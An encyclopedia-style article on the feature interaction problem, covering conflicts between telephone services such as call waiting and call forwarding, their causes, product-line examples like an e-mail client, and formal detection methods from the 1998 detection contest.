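# The feature interaction problem in telecommunications and modular software

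## Telephone features and the problem they created

The feature interaction problem is the difficulty of predicting and controlling what a system does when several separately built additions run at the same time. Telephone engineers ran into it first. From the 1960s, telephone companies offered optional services such as call waiting and call forwarding, and engineers found that two services could each work as specified and still give a wrong or confusing result when one customer had both. Programs assembled from optional parts have the same problem. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, at first in telephony and later in software generally.

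A *feature* is an increment of functionality that developers add to a *base system*, usually as an option and usually with little contact with the developers of other features. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, where B describes the base system and each F is a feature. The plus sign stands for whatever rule joins the parts (the *composition operator*), and under many such rules the order of the features matters.

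A *feature interaction* occurs when one feature changes how another behaves, so that the combination does something neither does alone. Some interactions are desirable. Zave gives the example of a subscriber who keeps a directory of nicknames for speed dialling. When his friend Alice rings, his caller display should show "Alice" instead of her number, which requires the speed-dialling feature to affect the caller display. Zave complains that most of the research literature treats every interaction as a fault.

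### The plain call and the programmable switch

In telephony the base system is the plain two-party call. A *switch*, the machine in a telephone exchange that connects one line to another, handles the call in a short series of steps. The June 1965 issue of the Bell Laboratories Record, the magazine of AT&T's research laboratories, describes these steps. The switch scans every line at short intervals and compares each line's current state with its state at the previous scan. When a caller lifts the receiver, the state changes and the switch sends dial tone. It records the digits as the caller dials them, then checks the other line. If that line is idle, the switch rings it and sends the caller a ringback tone. If the line is in use, the caller gets the busy tone and the attempt ends. Once somebody answers, the switch only scans the lines until the parties hang up, then disconnects them.

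*Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999) describes a telephone with basic service using only six states: idle, dial tone, busy tone, ringing, ringback and engaged. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) points out that a child can easily learn to use such a telephone, and discusses how added features spoil that simplicity.

Older exchanges carried out these steps with relays, and the logic lay in the wiring. Adding a service could require extensive rewiring and modified equipment. AT&T opened the No. 1 Electronic Switching System for service in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965. It kept its logic in a stored program of about 100,000 instruction words on plug-in memory cards, and engineers could change what the switch did by changing the cards. The Bell Laboratories Record says that electromechanical exchanges could also offer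 the new services with special equipment, so the computer mainly reduced their cost.

AT&T began with a trial of five optional services for 200 selected customers at Succasunna: short codes for frequently dialled numbers, two forms of conference call and two forms of call transfer. One article in the magazine said that features could be added "almost without limit". This referred to the machine's capacity, which depended on the volume of calls and hardly at all on the number of features. By 1974, according to McSorley and Freeman of AT&T, 475 exchanges of this type served almost six million lines. Customers on those lines could buy a package of call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling, of which call waiting was the most popular, according to *1A Voice Storage System* (1982). *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) reports that a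 switching system had hundreds of features and that such systems were among the largest pieces of software in the world.

### Two correct features and one incoming call

Suppose Bob subscribes to call waiting and to call forwarding on busy, which forwards calls only when his line is in use. He has chosen Carol's number as the destination. He is talking to Alice when Dave calls.

Bob's line is engaged, so the base system gives Dave the busy tone. Each of Bob's two features replaces this same step with something more useful.

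If Bob had only call waiting, Dave would hear ordinary ringing, and Bob would hear a short tone over his conversation with Alice. Bob could then briefly press the hook switch (a "flash") to put Alice on hold and talk to Dave, and flash again to switch back.

If Bob had only call forwarding on busy, the switch would send Dave's call to Carol, and her telephone would ring. Bob would hear nothing and go on talking.

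When both features are on, a call from Dave that arrives while Bob's line is busy meets the conditions of both. The specification of call waiting requires the switch to hold the call at Bob's line and offer it to him, while the specification of call forwarding requires the switch to send it away. The switch cannot do both with the same call. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, open their review of the field with this pair of features and observe that either choice compromises one of them. A fixed priority settles the matter only in a sense because, as Areces and colleagues remark, the network then effectively disables the feature that comes second. Without a fixed priority, the result may depend on an accident of the software, such as which code runs first.

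Neither feature has a bug, since both programs do what their specifications require. As a compromise, the switch could offer the call to Bob first and forward it to Carol if he ignores the tone. Many customers would probably like that, but neither specification includes it, so somebody who knows about both features has to think of it and write it down. It also wouldn't suit everyone, because a customer who forwards calls to a secretary may do so specifically to avoid hearing tones during a conversation.

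### Why separate testing misses it

Calder and colleagues write that developers usually build and test features in isolation or together with one particular service. The call waiting team sets up a plain line with call waiting, makes the line busy, places a second call and checks for the tone. The forwarding team tests its own feature the same way, checking that the call arrives at the other number. Both tests pass. Bob's failure occurs only when both features are on one line, and neither team has a reason to test that combination because neither specification mentions the other feature. The second feature may not even have existed when the first team ran its tests. By the 1990s the two teams might also work for different firms. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) describes an industry that wanted new features quickly and from competing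 suppliers, and calls feature interaction a major roadblock to getting them.

Even testing every pair of features on one line would miss conflicts between lines. In another example from Calder and colleagues, one subscriber has blocked outgoing calls to a certain number, and a second subscriber forwards his calls to that number when he is busy. Each line has only one feature and would pass any test on its own. But if the first subscriber calls the second while he is busy, the switch must either complete a call that the first has forbidden or refuse to forward one that the second wanted forwarded.

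*Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Laboratories, describes the laborious procedure engineers used for this. They compared each new feature with every existing one and worked out how the two should behave together. The paper's example is automatic callback, a feature for callers who reach a busy line. A caller cannot use it when calling someone who has call waiting, unless that person already has another call waiting. Someone with call waiting can still receive a second call during a conversation, so their line is not busy until another call is waiting.

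### How many combinations there are

The number of feature pairs grows quickly, because *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes a competition for detection methods that used twelve features. The organisers published ten features in February 1998, then added two more in July and asked for the new interactions. The two additions raised the number of pairs from 45 to 66, an increase of nearly half.

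Some interactions occur only when three features are combined, so checking every pair would miss them. Twelve features give 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples. Covering every possible interaction would require checking every subset of the features. Each feature is either on or off, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Excluding the plain call with no features and the twelve subsets with only one leaves 4,083 in which features could interact. A thirteenth feature would double the number of subsets to 8,192.

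A large number of combinations is a more serious problem when interactions are common. Griffeth, who worked at Bellcore, the research company of the regional telephone companies, checked how often eight common features interacted. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had interactions that somebody had already specified, and because some pairs interacted in more than one way, the total was 37. These were documented interactions, so the figure measures how often engineers had to make a decision about a pair. Telephones would have misbehaved much less often. The eight features also all act on the same simple call, with the same few tones and buttons, so the rate would probably be lower among features that have less to do with each other.

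Telephone systems have more than 4,096 situations to examine, because that count leaves out which subscriber has which feature and when in the call each feature acts. Calder and colleagues conclude that manual inspection and simple testing are both inadequate, and most methods in the later literature are designed to avoid examining every case.

### The same problem in product lines

A *software product line* is a family of programs built from a common base and a set of optional features. A *configuration* is a selection of features that yields one program in the family. A *feature module* is the code for a single feature, kept in a separate unit that a tool can merge with the rest of the code.

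*Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) uses a small e-mail client as a test case, and the client shows all three. The base is a plain client with one function for outgoing mail and one for incoming mail. The three features added to it are Encrypt, Decrypt, and Forward, which passes incoming messages on to another machine. The base with Encrypt added is an example of Zave's B + F1 in working code. The Encrypt module adds two fields to the message record, one to mark the message as encrypted and one for the key. It also replaces the outgoing mail function with a new version that encrypts the message and then calls the old function to send it.

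Three optional features would allow eight configurations, but Encrypt and Decrypt depend on each other, so only four are sensible: the base client alone, with Forward, with Encrypt and Decrypt, and with all three. Only the last has a problem. When an encrypted message arrives, the client decrypts it and Forward sends it on. If the client has no key for the new recipient, the message goes over the network as plain text, which Encrypt was meant to prevent. The developer of Forward had worked from the base client alone and had no reason to think about encryption.

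A telephone subscriber can turn many features on and off while the switch is running, whereas the developer of a product line often fixes the configuration when building the program. Feature combinations are counted the same way in both cases, but a product line can have far more of them. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) examines one part of BusyBox, a widely used bundle of Unix utilities, and reports 139 features in about 19,000 lines of code. Those features form 9,591 pairs, and if each could be turned on or off independently, there would be about 7 × 10^41 configurations.

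### A short history of the field

According to Areces and colleagues, the name "feature interaction" seems to date from 1983 and a large set of feature descriptions from Bellcore. Bredereke dates general awareness of the problem to the end of the 1980s. That fits Keck and Kuehn's 1998 survey, *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, which covers a decade of research from 1988 and describes the problem as a major obstacle to new telephone services. Bellcore's researchers did much to turn a complaint among engineers into a subject of research, and the 1993 benchmark by Cameron and colleagues gave researchers a shared set of examples, sorted by cause. The first international workshop on the problem met in Florida in December 1992, according to the FORCES Project's *Telecommunications Service Bibliography*, and six had been held by 2002. Telephone companies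 and universities both took part.

The idea of feature interaction spread gradually to other software. Calder and colleagues already mention computer-aided design and process planning as fields with the same difficulty. An e-mail client provided a more direct link to telephony, since Apel and colleagues took it from a specification by Hall that drew on AT&T's knowledge of e-mail systems. It has since become a standard test case for product lines, along with models of a lift and a mine pump. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* lists ten documented unwanted interactions for the e-mail client and five for each of the others. Zave answered "Not a chance" in her FAQ when asked whether internet telephony would make the problem go away, and in 2022 *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* still described feature interactions as a notorious problem.

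## How features that work alone come to conflict

Call waiting conflicts with call forwarding on busy because both replace the same step of the same call. Other features conflict for different reasons. Cameron and colleagues sorted the examples in their 1993 benchmark by cause, reasoning that problems with the same cause may have the same solution.

### Two lists of causes

The benchmark contains 22 numbered examples. Its authors also classified them by how many users it takes to produce the conflict and how many network components, such as exchanges and databases. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, tried a detection tool of their own on the benchmark and set out the examples in five groups:

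| What it takes to produce the conflict | Examples | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 5 | Call waiting and three-way calling on the same line |
| One user, several components | 3 | Credit-card calling and voice mail |
| Several users, one component | 2 | A subscriber who forwards his own line to a number he may not call |
| Several users, several components | 8 | Two lines that forward to each other |
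| A customer's feature and a system feature such as billing | 4 | Long-distance calling and the charge per message |

The largest group consists mostly of conflicts between different subscribers' lines, the kind that tests on a single line miss.

Bredereke's *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* lists the benchmark's causes of feature interaction under three headings. The first is violated assumptions about what a number refers to, what data a feature can obtain, who administers which part of the network, who controls the call and how the signals work. The second is the limits of the network, where telephones can send only a few signals and machines cannot pass each other enough information. The third is problems of any system spread over many machines, including competition for a resource, bad timing and operations that can be interrupted halfway.

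Zave lists eight causes of feature interaction. Features may treat the same condition in different ways or compete for a shared resource. Parties may have conflicting goals, and a signal may have more than one meaning. Engineers may use a two-party protocol for more than two parties, and assumptions about technology may later become false. A feature may also make an exception to a more general one, or refer to a role that another feature fills.

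The lists overlap a good deal. Both include shared resources, and a telephone with few buttons almost guarantees signals with several meanings. Zave's second cause, disagreement between the people on the call, is missing from the Bellcore list. Her list has no entry for timing, which the Bellcore list includes, although one of her best examples is a race between two copies of the same feature. Neither list divides the cases cleanly, and many of the examples below fit two or three entries.

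### A blocked number and a forwarded line

*A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) identifies violated assumptions as the most common cause of conflict between features. The standard example combines call forwarding with originating call screening, which blocks calls from a line to the numbers on a list. In Bredereke's version, a teenager's parents use screening to restrict his calls.

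Parents put a number on the list of those their home telephone may not call. Their son sets the home line to forward all incoming calls to that number, then dials the home number from the home telephone. The switch compares the dialled number with the list, finds no match and lets the call proceed. Call forwarding then sends the call to the forbidden number, which the switch has not checked against the list.

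Both features again met their specifications, but screening assumes that a caller reaches the number he dials. Nobody had reason to write this assumption down, because it is always true in a plain two-party call. Forwarding made it false without any change to the screening program.

The same thing can happen without trickery when the forwarding is on someone else's line, as in the earlier example. Au and Atlee use this case to state the hidden assumption as a condition that a program could check. Suppose A calls B, and B forwards to X. Their model records a physical connection from A to B, another from B to X, and a logical connection between A and X, the two people who end up talking. Screening requires that anyone with a logical connection to A has been checked against A's list and allowed. The switch checked only B's number, so the condition fails for X.

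Reversing the order, so that the switch applies forwarding first and then screens the resulting number, would stop the teenager, but Bredereke shows that it causes a different failure. A subscriber who has used screening to block all long-distance calls from his line visits a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards his calls to the friend's number. When somebody rings him, the switch replaces his number with the friend's, checks the new number against his screening list, finds that it is long-distance and blocks the call. He therefore receives none of the calls that would have reached him in the original order.

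One could defend this result if the subscriber pays for the forwarded part of the call, since he asked for no long-distance calls. But he also set up the forwarding himself and presumably expected it to work.

Bredereke argues that forwarding changes the meaning of "called user", a term that screening relies on, so changing the order of processing is the wrong fix. On a plain telephone, one term can stand for the number dialled, the line that rings and the person wanted, because all three correspond. After forwarding they no longer do, and engineers must redefine every feature that relies on the term. The Intelligent Network, the international standard for adding features to telephone exchanges, did not allow for such redefinition. It required features to be independent of each other, so nobody could build screening on top of forwarding, and it represented a forwarded call as two ordinary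 calls joined together.

The meaning of "caller" can change too. In an example from Zave, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and Carol blocks all calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks Bob's number against her list and finds no match, so her phone rings. If she misses the call and uses a call-return feature, it dials Bob's number, which forwards the call back to her.

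Some assumptions are about equipment. Zave describes a call waiting feature that interrupts every channel to the party on hold, which was sensible when the only channel carried voice. If a customer with a videophone takes a second, voice-only call, the picture from the first call stops as well, although only the sound needed to stop.

### Competing treatments and conflicting goals

Zave calls features that handle a busy line "busy treatments". They may forward the call, interrupt the conversation, try again later or offer voice mail. A customer can easily have several of them, which then compete to handle the same call. The same competition arises when nobody answers.

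Alice calls a company's sales department. A feature for the department selects Bob, who is on duty, and forwards the call to his mobile phone, which is switched off. Bob's personal voice mail answers and offers to take a message. Alice wanted to talk to any salesperson, and the department's feature could have found her another one if the call had returned to it, but Bob's voice mail had already answered. This may also be an example of what Zave means by features that fill a role, since the department's feature selected Bob as a salesperson and his voice mail handled the call as a private one.

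In another of her cases, one feature creates the condition that sets off the other. A subscriber has call blocking and voice mail. When someone on the blocked list calls, call blocking plays him the ringback tone but doesn't ring any telephone, so it sounds to him as if nobody is home. Voice mail starts whenever a call goes unanswered, so the blocked caller can leave a message.

In these examples, a better rule could probably satisfy the subscriber. This is harder when the people on the call want opposite things. Calling number delivery shows the caller's number to the person receiving the call, and a second feature lets callers withhold it. In Au and Atlee's account of the benchmark example, the caller's feature changes the number in the request before the request reaches the other line. Calling number delivery then shows whatever number arrives. The caller's number stays private, but the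 person receiving the call doesn't find out who is calling, despite subscribing to a feature for that purpose.

Bredereke suggests that the display could show 1-111-1111-1111 for callers with unlisted numbers. This weakens one feature to preserve the other, and he offers no way to keep both in full. Better equipment won't remove the conflict. Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against Tina, a design for an entirely new telecommunications architecture, and found that number delivery and number blocking could still conflict.

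### Signals with more than one meaning

A telephone of the 1990s had twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones. Bredereke points out that the available features needed far more signals than that, so their designers reused the ones they had. Many designers assumed that their feature would be the only one in use on the telephone.

Credit-card calling and voice mail, for example, can both use the "#" key. A traveller wants to check her voice mail from someone else's telephone, so she dials the credit-card calling feature and enters her card number and PIN. To save her from entering them again for the next call, the feature lets her press "#" at the end of a call and dial another number. It must therefore monitor the call for "#" throughout. She dials her own number, and her voice mail answers. She has to press "#" before she can identify herself as the mailbox's owner, but when she does,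 the credit-card feature ends the call and waits for her to dial a new number.

A caller who uses the card to reach her voice mail will fail at the same point every time. Her voice mail works when she calls without the card, and the card works for calls that don't need "#". Bredereke notes that the telephone system can't tell which of the two meanings of "#" she intends. The card service he once subscribed to solved the problem by requiring customers to hold "#" down for at least two seconds, which in effect added a thirteenth button. He doubts that existing telephones could provide enough extra signals of this kind for all the features.

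Machines also misinterpret signals. Zave describes Alice, who has arranged for a conference system to call her at two o'clock. She has a Find Me feature, which tries several telephones in turn to locate her. When the conference system calls, Find Me plays an announcement asking the caller to wait. The conference system treats the announcement as a person answering and prompts for a PIN. Nobody enters one within the time limit, so the system hangs up before Alice can answer.

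Problems also come from signals that engineers designed for two-party calls. Suppose Carol is talking to Bob and uses three-way calling to add Alice. Carol's telephone produces its own ringing and busy tones, but only when it receives a signal about the progress of the call. Somewhere in the network, a feature or an interface discards the signal about Alice's telephone as an error, because in a two-party call such signals should arrive only before anyone answers, and Carol is already in a conversation. Carol hears nothing, concludes that three-way calling is broken and gives up, perhaps while Alice's telephone is ringing.

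Zave thought that internet telephony would relieve only one of her eight causes, the overloaded signals. Even this relief was partial, because some internet telephone features still sent their signals as sounds in the voice channel. Her 2007 paper on these features, listed on her web page *About Feature Interaction*, proposes a way to eliminate some of the resulting interactions and leaves the others for future work.

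### Shared equipment

Call waiting and three-way calling both need a bridge, a piece of equipment that lets one line take part in two calls. Au and Atlee describe a switch that has only one bridge for each line. If a subscriber is talking to B and uses call waiting to accept a call from C, the bridge is in use and she can't start a three-way call. She has no way of knowing why three-way calling, which would have worked before she accepted C's call, now fails.

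The shared resource can also be a limited number of database queries. A pizza chain advertises a single telephone number for all its branches. When somebody dials it, the switch queries a database to find the right branch for the caller's area. Originating call screening also queries a database, to get the list of blocked numbers. According to Bredereke, a switch may limit the number of queries, for instance to one per call, to protect against endless loops. If screening uses up that one query, the switch can't find out which branch to ring, and a customer with call screening can't order a pizza.

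The limit was a reasonable precaution, and neither feature exceeds it on its own. Bredereke mentions allowing one more query, but follows the suggestion with two question marks. A third feature that needed the database would presumably bring the problem back.

### Two callers who never connect

Zave's example of a race involves only one feature, "Call ASAP", which two people use at the same time. The feature helps a subscriber reach somebody whose line is busy. It waits until the other person's telephone is idle and checks that the subscriber's is idle too. It then rings the subscriber, rings the other person and connects them. If any step fails, it sets a timer and starts again a short time later.

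Alice and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other while Alice is on another call. When she hangs up, both telephones are idle. Alice's copy of the feature finds both lines free and calls Alice. At about the same moment, Bob's copy also finds both lines free and calls Bob. Each copy then tries to call the other telephone, which is now busy. Both attempts fail, both timers start, and both copies try again at about the same time with the same result. Both lines work and are idle between attempts, but the two copies keep blocking each other's calls.

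Each check is correct when the feature makes it, but a line that was idle then can be busy by the time the feature calls it. A random delay before each new attempt would probably let one copy of the feature call before the other does, but a programmer who tested the feature with only one subscriber would never find out that the delay was needed.

The Bellcore benchmark has a similar case in which the failure continues only if people keep retrying. Au and Atlee describe a caller who uses automatic callback to reach B, whose line is busy. When B hangs up, the switch alerts the caller. At the same moment, B uses automatic recall, which rings the last person who called. Each feature detects that the other line is busy and offers to try again. The collision can repeat as long as both users accept, though one of them is likely to hesitate or give up eventually, which breaks the pattern.

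When two lines forward to each other, a call to either goes back and forth and never rings a telephone. This is another case of a feature in conflict with itself. The previous section left out such cases, so its count of pairs was too low. The twelve features of the detection contest form 66 pairs of different features, and 78 pairs if each feature is also paired with itself.

### Interactions that people want

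Sometimes two features are valuable because they interact. Zave describes a physician who has a separate telephone number for his medical work. When he rings a patient from home, an identification feature sends this number instead of his home number. The patient misses the call and rings back after the physician has left home. Because the patient dials the work number, the call goes through the physician's Find Me feature, which locates him. If the identification feature had sent his home number, the patient's call would not have reached him. Sending the work number also keeps his home number private.

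Au and Atlee say that features interact by definition, since a feature's purpose is to modify what is already there. Engineers therefore have to find unplanned interactions and check that the planned ones work. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) add in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* that a planned interaction should still conform to each feature's specified behaviour. Some interactions exist only because engineers gave one feature precedence over another.

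Zave calls an interaction good if it results in desirable behaviour, and she says that the boundary between good and bad is often subjective. For example, the teenager who reached the blocked number and the caller who withheld his number both got what they wanted.

Even a single subscriber's wishes may be hard to guess. Zave mentions a feature that moves a call in progress from one telephone to another. If the subscriber also has call waiting and a second person is on hold, the feature could move both calls, move one and drop the other, or move neither until only one call is left. Somebody has to decide which the subscriber should get, and the two features must then work together to provide it.

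Her most instructive case is one where Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol. When somebody calls Alice, whether Carol's telephone should ring depends on something the switch has no record of.

Suppose Alice is on holiday and her secretary, Bob, takes her calls. Bob is away from his desk and can be reached at Carol's telephone, so a call to Alice should go there.

Suppose that Bob is on holiday and Alice is using his office, so she has forwarded her calls to his telephone. Bob has forwarded his calls to Carol, his secretary. A call for Alice should ring in Bob's office, but if the switch follows both instructions, it sends the call to Carol.

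The switch has the same two entries in both situations, one forwarding Alice's number to Bob's and the other forwarding Bob's to Carol's, so no rule that uses only these entries can handle both correctly. A rule that always follows the chain to its end gets the second situation wrong, and a rule that stops after one step gets the first wrong.

A specification by Bredereke suggests that the missing information is why a call is being forwarded. He distinguishes the telephone, the person and the role in which the person receives a call, so forwarding can either follow a person to another telephone or transfer a person's role to somebody else. The calls in Zave's example reach the right place if each subscriber uses the appropriate kind. In the first case, Alice transfers her role to Bob, and Bob's calls follow him to Carol's telephone, so the call for Alice goes there too. In the second, Alice's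 calls follow her to Bob's office and stop there, because Bob has transferred only his own role to Carol. The drawback is that people have to tell the switch why they are forwarding their calls, using only the twelve buttons on a telephone.

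## Defining interactions and searching telephone models for them

Engineers found most of the conflicts described so far by thinking through examples. To search for conflicts with a program, they need a model of the telephone system that the program can run and a definition of "interaction" that the program can check.

### The standard definition

Let N stand for the plain network, F1 to Fn for the features and ⊕ for the composition operator that joins them. For each feature Fi, somebody writes a *property* Pi, a precise statement of what the feature must always or never do. The notation S ⊨ P means that the system S satisfies P in every run, and ∧ means "and". In this notation du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, following a 1994 framework by Combes and Pickin, defines an interaction by two lines that must both hold:

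N ⊕ Fi ⊨ Pi, for every i from 1 to n

N ⊕ F1 ⊕ … ⊕ Fn ⊭ P1 ∧ … ∧ Pn

The first line requires each feature to work when it is the only one added, which rules out ordinary bugs. The second line requires at least one property to fail once all the features are present.

The teenager who forwards his parents' line to a blocked number fits this definition. Call screening's property requires that the line never be connected to a number on its list. Screening alone satisfies this property because, without other features, callers reach the number they dial. Forwarding's property requires that calls to the line go to the chosen number, and forwarding alone satisfies it. If the line has both features and the chosen number is blocked, the switch has to violate one of the two properties.

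The definition covers fewer cases than Zave's use of the word. In her example, a physician rings a patient, and one feature sends the physician's work number so that another can find him when the patient rings back. The two features affect each other, but this definition doesn't count the case because no property fails. People must also build the model, choose ⊕ and state every Pi before a tool can check the two lines, and the tool can't report the violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

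### Definitions that need no feature properties

Calder and colleagues sort the formal methods in their review into three groups. Some researchers write only properties and look for contradictions among them. Others write only a model of behaviour and look for general faults, such as deadlock (the system can do nothing more) or nondeterminism (two possible reactions to one event, with no rule for choosing between them). The rest write both properties and a model, and use the standard definition. The review has 14 examples that use behaviour alone, ten that use both and seven that use properties alone. Bredereke (1996), in *Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification*, similarly divides the field into methods that check two separate descriptions of a system against each other and methods that need only one.

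Several of the telephone conflicts are general faults. When Dave calls Bob's busy line, call waiting and call forwarding on busy both respond to the same event, so the outcome is nondeterministic unless somebody has set a priority. Two lines that forward to each other produce an endless loop. A search for deadlocks, loops and nondeterminism would find no fault in the teenager's call, because the switch follows one definite sequence of steps and the call ends normally. That call is an error only because it defeats the purpose of screening, which somebody has to specify in the tool.

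On the other hand, a search for general faults can find a conflict that nobody thought of, so Calder and colleagues suggest that behaviour-only methods may be better at finding unpredicted interactions. But such a search also produces false alarms. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* proposes criteria that every interaction meets, though harmless combinations can meet them too. A tool marks all the suspicious spots in a specification, and engineers examine each one by hand and add their decisions to the specification. The method's usefulness depends on how many spots the tool marks.

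### Features that withdraw base behaviour

In ordinary logic, adding an assumption never removes a conclusion. If N implies P, then N and F together also imply P. Logicians call this *monotonic* reasoning. Adding a telephone feature is *non-monotonic* because it removes behaviour that the base system had. On a plain network, a caller who dials an engaged line hears the busy tone. If the person called has call waiting, the caller hears ringing instead, so it is no longer true that engaged lines give a busy tone.

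The operator ⊕ cannot simply mean "and", with N ⊕ F asserting everything in both descriptions. If N and F1 together imply P1, then N, F1 and F2 together also imply P1, and the same goes for P2. The combination would therefore satisfy both properties whatever the features were, and no features would ever count as interacting under the standard definition. Conflicting features would make the combined description contradictory, but a contradictory description implies every property. Call waiting would also contradict the plain network before any second feature was added, since the plain network gives the caller a busy tone where call waiting gives him ringing.

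The operator ⊕ must therefore let a feature override the base system, and the modeller must decide how much of the basic call behaviour to keep. Calder and colleagues credit Velthuijsen with first stating this difficulty. He suggested using logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, but most researchers kept to ordinary logic and worked around the problem.

Calder and colleagues single out Hall's method. He describes each feature with a *foreground*, the behaviour it exists to provide, and a *background*, the ordinary call behaviour around it, which other features may change. When one feature's foreground alters only another's background, the method doesn't count this as a conflict, which removes many spurious reports.

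The full description of calling number delivery, for example, contains the whole plain call, with a single addition for the display. It therefore includes the ringing of an idle telephone when somebody dials it, which call forwarding stops. If a tool treated the whole description as a requirement, it would report a conflict between the two features even if every display worked correctly. If it treated the ringing as background and the display as foreground, it would report only a number that fails to appear or one that appears where it shouldn't.

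### Disagreement about the definition in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a definition of feature interaction. *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), short for "What is a Feature Interaction?", is a talk given at a workshop on feature-oriented software development in March 2026. It starts from a 2013 textbook's definition of an interaction as "emergent behavior that cannot be easily deduced" from the individual features. The word "easily" is a weak point, because what one engineer can easily deduce may surprise another.

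One example from Böhm and colleagues is a small graph program with two optional features, Directed and Weighted. When Directed is off, the program compares the weights of two edges, but edges have a weight only when Weighted is on, so the program doesn't compile with both features off. Böhm and colleagues count this as an interaction, although neither feature is present. Under the standard definition, no feature causes the failure, because N, the program without either feature, fails by itself.

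The same program has a second fault, a missing bracket and semicolon whenever Directed is on. In their talk, Böhm and colleagues class this as an interaction between one feature and the base code, whereas the standard definition treats it as an ordinary bug because the feature already fails alone. They see no interaction in a third fault, a wrong comparison in the base code that makes a test fail. They propose to describe each interaction by the number of features involved and a logical formula for the configurations in which it occurs. Unlike the standard definition, the formula can include features that must be off.

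### A model of number delivery and forwarding

For the 1998 detection contest, the organisers described the plain call and each feature as a diagram of events such as "Off-hook A" and "Dial A B". Their network had telephones, a switch, a computer that ran some of the features and a billing system. A user could only lift the receiver, replace it, dial a number or flash the hook switch.

The winning team, which included du Bousquet, turned each diagram into a set of automata, simple machines that move from one state to another when an event occurs. The plain call needs two automata, one for the caller and one for the person called. Forwarding needs three, because it also involves the person who receives the forwarded call. The team wrote the automata in Lustre, a language in which every part of a program reads its inputs and produces its outputs at the same tick of a clock. A Lustre model is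 therefore smaller, because it doesn't have to cover all the orders in which the parts might act. Each model had four telephones, each with at most two features.

The team then turned the informal requirements of each feature into properties. One property of number delivery is that a subscriber's telephone displays a caller's number if and only if it starts ringing for that caller. In the notation of the paper, for a subscriber x and a caller z:

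Display(x, z) ⇔ StartRinging(x, z)

Suppose Bob and Carol both have number delivery, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. Dave dials Bob's number while Carol's telephone is idle, so her telephone rings. But number delivery, as the contest specified it, reacts to the number that the caller dials. Dave's number therefore appears on Bob's telephone, which isn't ringing, and Carol's telephone shows no number.

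The property fails twice, because Carol's telephone rings without a display and Bob's has a display without ringing. Each feature satisfies its requirements when used alone, so the failures are two interactions between the same two features.

### How the composition operator hides an interaction

Whether a tool finds both depends on ⊕. In du Bousquet's model, every feature outputs at each tick whether it is active, and an active feature may send no message. This distinguishes a feature that is deliberately silent from one that has nothing to do with the call. If no feature is active, the telephones get the signals of the plain call. If one is active, they get its signals instead. The team tried two rules for when both features are active.

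Under the first rule, one feature has priority and the model discards the other's signals. If forwarding has priority in Dave's call, the model discards number delivery's signal to show his number on Bob's telephone. Forwarding sends no message to Bob's display, so it stays blank. Dave's number is still missing from Carol's telephone, but it no longer appears on Bob's by mistake, so a tool that checks this model reports one interaction.

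The second rule gives neither feature priority and merges their signals. The team coded each signal as a row of bits, with all zeros for "no message", and combined two rows by setting a bit wherever either row had it set. Combining a message with "no message" leaves it unchanged, so forwarding can't suppress Dave's number and the second interaction appears. Two identical messages also merge unchanged, but two different messages produce a row that matches no defined message. For example, if dial tone were 001 and busy tone 010, the result would be 011, which the tool reports as undefined. The team could therefore look for undefined signals as a general fault, in addition to checking the properties.

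Du Bousquet reports that the second rule revealed more interactions, but it is less clear that this rule described a telephone network better. If a real switch gave forwarding priority in the way the first rule does, Dave's number would never appear on Bob's telephone, and the second interaction would exist only in the model. That risk is probably acceptable in a search at the design stage, when nobody may have fixed the priorities yet. However, the list of interactions depends on the choice of ⊕ as well as on the features.

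### Guided random testing

The team searched the models with Lutess, a testing tool developed in Grenoble. Lutess connects three programs: the model of the switch, a generator that simulates the telephone users, and an *oracle* that checks whether the inputs and outputs satisfy the properties.

At each tick the generator picks a physically possible action at random. For instance, Dave can't lift his receiver twice without replacing it in between. The model reacts, and the oracle records whether every property still holds. The generator also receives the model's reaction, because that determines what the users can do next. The cycle repeats for as many steps as the tester chose. In the worked case, the oracle reports a failure at the tick when Dave dials Bob's number, and the record of earlier ticks shows how the model got there.

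Users who act completely at random waste many steps. With four telephones, for example, such a user dials his own number a quarter of the time. Lutess therefore lets the tester guide the generator by making some actions more likely, by describing typical sequences of actions, or by steering the model towards states in which a property could fail.

The tester also has to decide which features each person subscribes to. If Carol did not have number delivery, her blank display would not be a violation, and the tester would miss the first of the two interactions. The team tried several arrangements of subscribers for each pair of features to reduce this risk.

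A test that finds no interaction is hard to interpret, since the two features may be compatible or the random users may never have activated them together. The team added counters to the oracle to record how often each feature was activated, which at least identifies tests that did not exercise the features.

### The 1998 contest

*A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) says the contest was meant to test and compare different approaches. Entrants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features from the requirements. They had five months for the first ten features and about two weeks for the remaining two, according to the *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions*. The short second phase resembled the situation of a telephone company adding features to a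 system it has already analysed. Six contestants submitted entries. The journal Computer Networks later published a selection of their papers, and researchr's *Computer Networks* page lists Hall's foreground and background models and the paper on Lutess among the contents.

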